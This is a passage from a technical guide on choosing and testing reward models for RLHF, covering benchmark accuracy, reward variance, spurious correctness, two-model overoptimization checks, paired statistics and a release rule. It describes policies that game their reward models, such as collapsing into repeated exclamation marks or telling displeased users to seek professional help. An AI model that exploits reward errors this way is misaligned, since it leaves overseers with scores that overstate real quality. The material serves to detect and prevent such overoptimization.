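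The third test uses answers from a policy that has already been optimized somewhat. The final reward model in the same project ranked 74% of test pairs correctly when the answers came from the original model, 70% when an earlier reward model had picked them by best-of-n, and 67% when they came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. The reward model may have become less reliable, or the pairs may have been harder to rank because the answers were better and closer in quality. Having two people judge each pair helps tell these explanations apart. If their agreement falls by as much as the reward model's accuracy does, the pairs are probably harder.

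### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can disagree

The next two tests optimize against the reward model, and Malik and colleagues ran both. For best-of-n, they had an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model write 16 answers to each prompt in seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The average quality of the selected answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. They chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger ones got so many of the 16 right that it hardly mattered which answer was selected. A developer who builds a similar test therefore needs prompts that the policy answers correctly only some of the time.

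For reinforcement learning, they trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1. The table shows eight of the runs.

| Reward model's starting point | Training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork pairs | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu pairs, one epoch at a high learning rate | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
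| Tulu | Tulu pairs, three epochs at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu | Tulu pairs, labels reversed | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu pairs, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork pairs | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu pairs | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | Skywork pairs only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

Nine of the reward models started from Tulu models and trained on data that included the prompts used for PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Even the reward model that did worst in the epoch study led to a policy as good as the rest. Very low benchmark scores did predict poor policies, so the benchmark works better for rejecting bad reward models than for ranking decent ones.

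This near-equality may be partly due to how the researchers reported the results. They took the best intermediate checkpoint of each policy over a range of settings, which hides any later collapse. Policies trained on two different reward models could reach the same peak but differ greatly in how long they stay near it.

The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17, yet training against them left the policy at 54.5 to 56.4, little better than where it began. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. Tulu and Llama Instruct descend from the same pretrained model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the problem. The Llama-based models also did best at picking among Tulu's own answers, so poor ranking of the starting policy's outputs can't be the reason. PPO usually moves the policy much further than best-of-16 selection does, so the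 problem probably arose as the policy changed during training, but the experiments do not identify the cause.

Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model rather than download the finished reward model. They found the same pattern with RM-Bench and other accuracy benchmarks.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

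Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an answer more likely roughly in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average score for that prompt. Suppose one reward model gives four answers scores of 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, in the right order. Another gives them 0, 1, 3 and 2, swapping the best two. The second model gets one of the six pairwise comparisons wrong, but a policy trained with it learns to avoid the worst answer about a hundred times faster.

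Multiplying the first model's scores by 100 would fix this example, but not the general problem. A reward model may give very different scores to fluent text and gibberish, or to answers to easy and hard prompts, while giving nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. Scaling the scores would enlarge all these differences by the same factor.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time needed to improve a policy by a given amount grows at least as fast as

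(average variance of the scores within a prompt)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold, however accurate the reward model is. Experiments testing this effect used five reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models, plus an artificial one that ranked every pair correctly but gave them scores that were close together. The reward model that supplied the labels served as the true reward.

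| Reward function | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial, perfect ranking | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

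The policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, improved much more slowly with the artificial reward, which was designed to be accurate but nearly flat, than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a rank correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only six reward functions, including the artificial one, so the negative figure does not mean that accuracy is harmful.

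Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one policy to another. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it raised its own score the most, but without a matching gain in true reward. For best-of-n sampling, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because only the ranking of the outputs matters.

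A developer can measure how much of the variance in a reward model's scores is useful for training the policy by sampling ten answers to each of several hundred prompts, which takes little compute. The developer standardizes the scores over the whole set, then averages the variance within each prompt. An average of 0.1 would mean that 90% of the variance comes from differences between prompts, which the policy can't change.

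*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, takes the policy into account when measuring accuracy. It counts a wrong ranking only if the worse answer also scores above the policy's average for that prompt. If the better answer scores −1, the worse one 0 and the policy's average answer 2, training will make both less likely, so the mistake does little harm. Across 13 reward models and four policies, this "harm-aware" accuracy usually predicted the policy's improvement better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. A developer can use harm-aware accuracy to help choose which reward models go into a pilot run, but the pilot run is still necessary.

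### Correct verdicts with bad reasons

Generative reward models, which write out a judgment before naming the better answer, allow another kind of check. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks were within 0.6 points of each other. It then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside tests and the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

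The written judgments suggest why. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The better answer is kind and offers practical advice, and the worse one is a clinical note about anxiety. A reward model picks the right answer because it has a bulleted list. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness and measure it as

spurious correctness = correct verdicts with a mismatched reason / all correct verdicts

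A second model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote reference explanations and judged whether each reason matched them. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had mismatched reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The paper's fidelity score, which is the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching reason, correlated with policy performance at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with only 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy.

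That contrast depends heavily on one of the seven policies compared, the one that collapsed. Without it, correlations recalculated from the published scores are 0.81 to 0.92 for the fidelity score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide among the policies that trained normally, but it did not predict the collapse. Two of the seven reward models were also trained to match such reference explanations, which favors the new measure.

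An ordinary reward model outputs a number without an explanation, so this check does not apply directly. The closest substitute is to strip the style from preferred answers, as DynaCF does during training, and count how many rankings reverse.

### Other benchmarks from 2026

*RMGAP* (2026) tests how well 24 model configurations, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, handle diverse preferences. It measures accuracy on pairs and, like RewardBench 2, how often a model ranks the preferred answer above all the alternatives. It also rewords the prompts to check whether the ranking stays the same.

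*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. Both answers in each of the 2,830 pairs are meant to be good, but only one meets the user's criteria. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored no higher than 75.9% in any of the three subject areas. Ma and colleagues report that scores on their benchmark predict best-of-n and PPO results better than scores on earlier personalized benchmarks do.

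But a high score on this benchmark is hard to interpret. In the main test, the reward models never received the user's profile, so they had to infer the preference from the question. The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general. People rated their helpfulness at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred answers. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote all the answers it later judged. The benchmark is relevant to a developer whose product adapts to individual users, but much less so to one who wants a single shared standard.

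The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the link between reward model accuracy and policy performance as still poorly understood. Even with these benchmarks, developers still need to test a reward model with their own policy.

### The two-model check

During a trial run, the developer needs a measure of quality other than the reward model's score. Human judgments are the best measure but are slow to collect. A faster first check uses two reward models trained on separate halves of the data, as in the 2022 experiment at Anthropic. The developer optimizes a policy against the first model only, scores the policy's answers with both models at regular intervals, and looks for the point where the second model's score stops rising.

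Suppose that after 1,000 steps the policy's score has risen by 1.2 points under the first reward model and 1.1 under the second. After 3,000 steps the gains are 2.4 and 1.3, and after 5,000 they are 3.1 and 1.1. Most of the rise in the first model's score after step 1,000 came from errors specific to that model, and training should stop near step 3,000 at the latest.

Bai and colleagues ran this check with policies and reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two scores always agreed early in training and diverged later, but they agreed for longer when the reward models were larger. Each reward model in the check is trained on only half the data, so a final model trained on all of it should be somewhat more robust.

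The researchers acknowledge that the check, like an ensemble, can't detect errors that both models make, such as a preference for long answers. Close agreement between the scores is therefore weak evidence of quality, although a gap between them is good evidence of overoptimization.

Human judgments at a few checkpoints cover the blind spot, and they can also test whether gains in the reward model's score match gains in human preference. If the average score has risen by 2, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will prefer the new policy's answers in roughly 88% of comparisons. If they prefer them in only 65%, the score has overstated the improvement. In the Anthropic project, crowd workers preferred the new policy's answers less often than the reward model predicted.

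A trial should use the same algorithm and settings as the planned run. *You Only Judge Once* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, tested several settings for training a policy against an ordinary reward model. Training was fairly stable with one setting. With another, the policy answered every input with repeated exclamation marks, and with a third, its hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. A trial with the first setting would not have revealed the other two problems.

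### An invented choice between two models

In an invented example, a team must choose between reward models A and B. It tests both on the same 1,000 held-out pairs and on the same 1,000 pairs of answers from its current policy, which was trained against neither model. If the policy had been trained against A, many of its answers would have been ones that A in particular scores wrongly, and the comparison would have been unfair to A.

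The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Model | Held-out pairs | Policy outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 74% (standard error 1.4) | 66% (standard error 1.5) |
| B | 72% (standard error 1.4) | 70% (standard error 1.4) |

A looks better on held-out pairs, but B leads by four points on policy outputs. If their results came from separate samples, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.1 points. The gap would then be 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

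But both models judged the same pairs, so the team can use McNemar's test, a more sensitive paired test. It ignores the pairs that both models got right or both got wrong, since these can't show which model is better.

| Result | Held-out pairs | Policy outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 650 | 600 |
| Only A right | 90 | 60 |
| Only B right | 70 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 190 | 240 |

The test statistic is

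z = (difference between the two middle counts) / √(sum of the two middle counts)

On held-out pairs, z is 20/√160, or about 1.6, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time. On policy outputs, z is 40/√160, or about 3.2, and the corresponding figure is about 0.2%. B's advantage on policy outputs is therefore probably real, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 6.5 points, but A's advantage on held-out pairs may be due to chance.

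The same four-point gap would not have passed the test if the models had disagreed on more than about 416 of the policy's pairs. The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, so if several came from one prompt, the team should resample whole prompts to estimate the error.

The team now favors B, but accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how reinforcement learning will turn out, so they run a pilot. They first standardize both reward models' scores so that the same KL coefficient has a similar effect with each. Then they do four short training runs from the same starting model, two with each reward model, using different random seeds, and compare checkpoints at the same KL divergence.

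People compare the two policies' answers to 400 new prompts without knowing which policy wrote which. Each seed accounts for half of the comparisons. They have a preference in 300 cases and choose the policy trained with B in 172 of them, or 57%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 63%. The team chooses B, provided both of its seeds did well and its answers have not just become longer.

A pilot of this size can miss small differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, the team needs about 200 comparisons with a clear preference. To detect 55%, it needs about 780. If the result had been 156 wins out of 300, the pilot would not have shown a clear difference between the models, and B's better accuracy on policy outputs would have been a reasonable tiebreaker.

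### When to stop the policy and when to retrain

Overoptimization sets in at different points in different projects. In the PPO experiments of *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, it was obvious with an ordinary reward model on familiar prompts, but there was no clear sign of it with a stronger base model and unfamiliar prompts. Teams therefore have to use the pilot to set the stopping point.

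If quality has peaked at an acceptable level, the developer can stop training and keep the checkpoint from the peak. It is better to retrain the reward model if the peak is too low, or if the model's accuracy on fresh policy outputs has dropped well below the rate at which two people agree. Growing disagreement among ensemble members is another warning sign, though the members can also all make the same mistake.

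The distribution of scores can show which part of the training has gone too far. Bai and colleagues trained policies that told users to seek professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. The policies' scores on harmful prompts had reached the top of the range in the preference data, while their scores on helpfulness prompts were still well within it. The researchers had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and they partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts.

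The same project also retrained its reward models about once a week for five weeks, adding comparisons of the latest policies' answers each time. To separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data, the researchers trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's answers and another on the same number of comparisons split among the original model, best-of-n choices and the newer policies. Crowd workers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

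*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied how best to repeat this cycle. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and ran PPO for 6,000 steps, usually with eight random seeds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence when the policy started afresh each round.

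Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Some of this leveling off is expected given the amount of data. Under the formula of Aouad and colleagues, going from 1,000 pairs to 2,000 raises the square root of log M by 0.13, but going from 3,000 to 4,000 raises it by only 0.05. A project that collects far more data in each round might level off at a different point. The gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the experiment could not show whether repeated rounds fix errors that human raters share.

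Two of the choices within each round made a large difference:

- Training the new reward model on the pairs from all rounds worked better than using only the latest pairs or a sample of fixed size. Averaging the scores or weights of reward models from different rounds brought no clear gain over the newest one, although averaging scores helped more with reward models of 160 million parameters.
- Starting each new policy from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy instead, it could not recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

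A developer who finds that a policy has collapsed should discard its weights but keep its answers for raters to label. If a third round of labelling brings little improvement, another round of the same kind is unlikely to help much, and the money is better spent on different raters, new kinds of prompts or a larger reward model.

### A written release rule

A team should write down its rule for accepting a reward model before it sees any results, so that nobody can lower a threshold to pass a model they favor. The example below is for the hypothetical team described above. Its thresholds are judgments that no study has tested, and other teams would need to set their own.

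1. Approval covers one starting policy, one set of prompts, one training algorithm and one KL limit. If any of these changes, repeat steps 4 to 6.
2. On held-out pairs, the new model's accuracy is no more than 2 points below that of the current model. In the highest-scoring tenth of answers, its average confidence is within 5 points of its accuracy.
3. On at least two new sources, no category is significantly worse than with the current model in a paired test. Two people have read the 50 most confident errors and found no common cause that a policy could exploit.
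4. On 1,000 fresh pairs of policy outputs, with two raters for each pair, the new model is significantly more accurate than the current one.
5. In best-of-16 sampling on 300 prompts, people prefer its choices to those of the current model more often than not.
6. In pilot runs with two random seeds, people prefer the new policy to the current one, and the 95% interval for the win rate lies entirely above 50%. Answer length, the share of lists and the rate of refusals stay within the range of the preference data.
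7. The full run stops at 80% of the KL divergence at which human-judged quality peaked in the pilot, or earlier if human ratings fall at two checkpoints in a row.
8. The team labels 500 new policy outputs every month. If accuracy drops by more than 5 points and agreement between raters does not, it retrains the reward model on all the data and restarts the policy from the original fine-tuned model.
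9. A model that fails any step goes back for changes, and the team tests the next version on new pairs. Anyone who wants an exception must put the reason in writing, and someone outside the training team must approve it.
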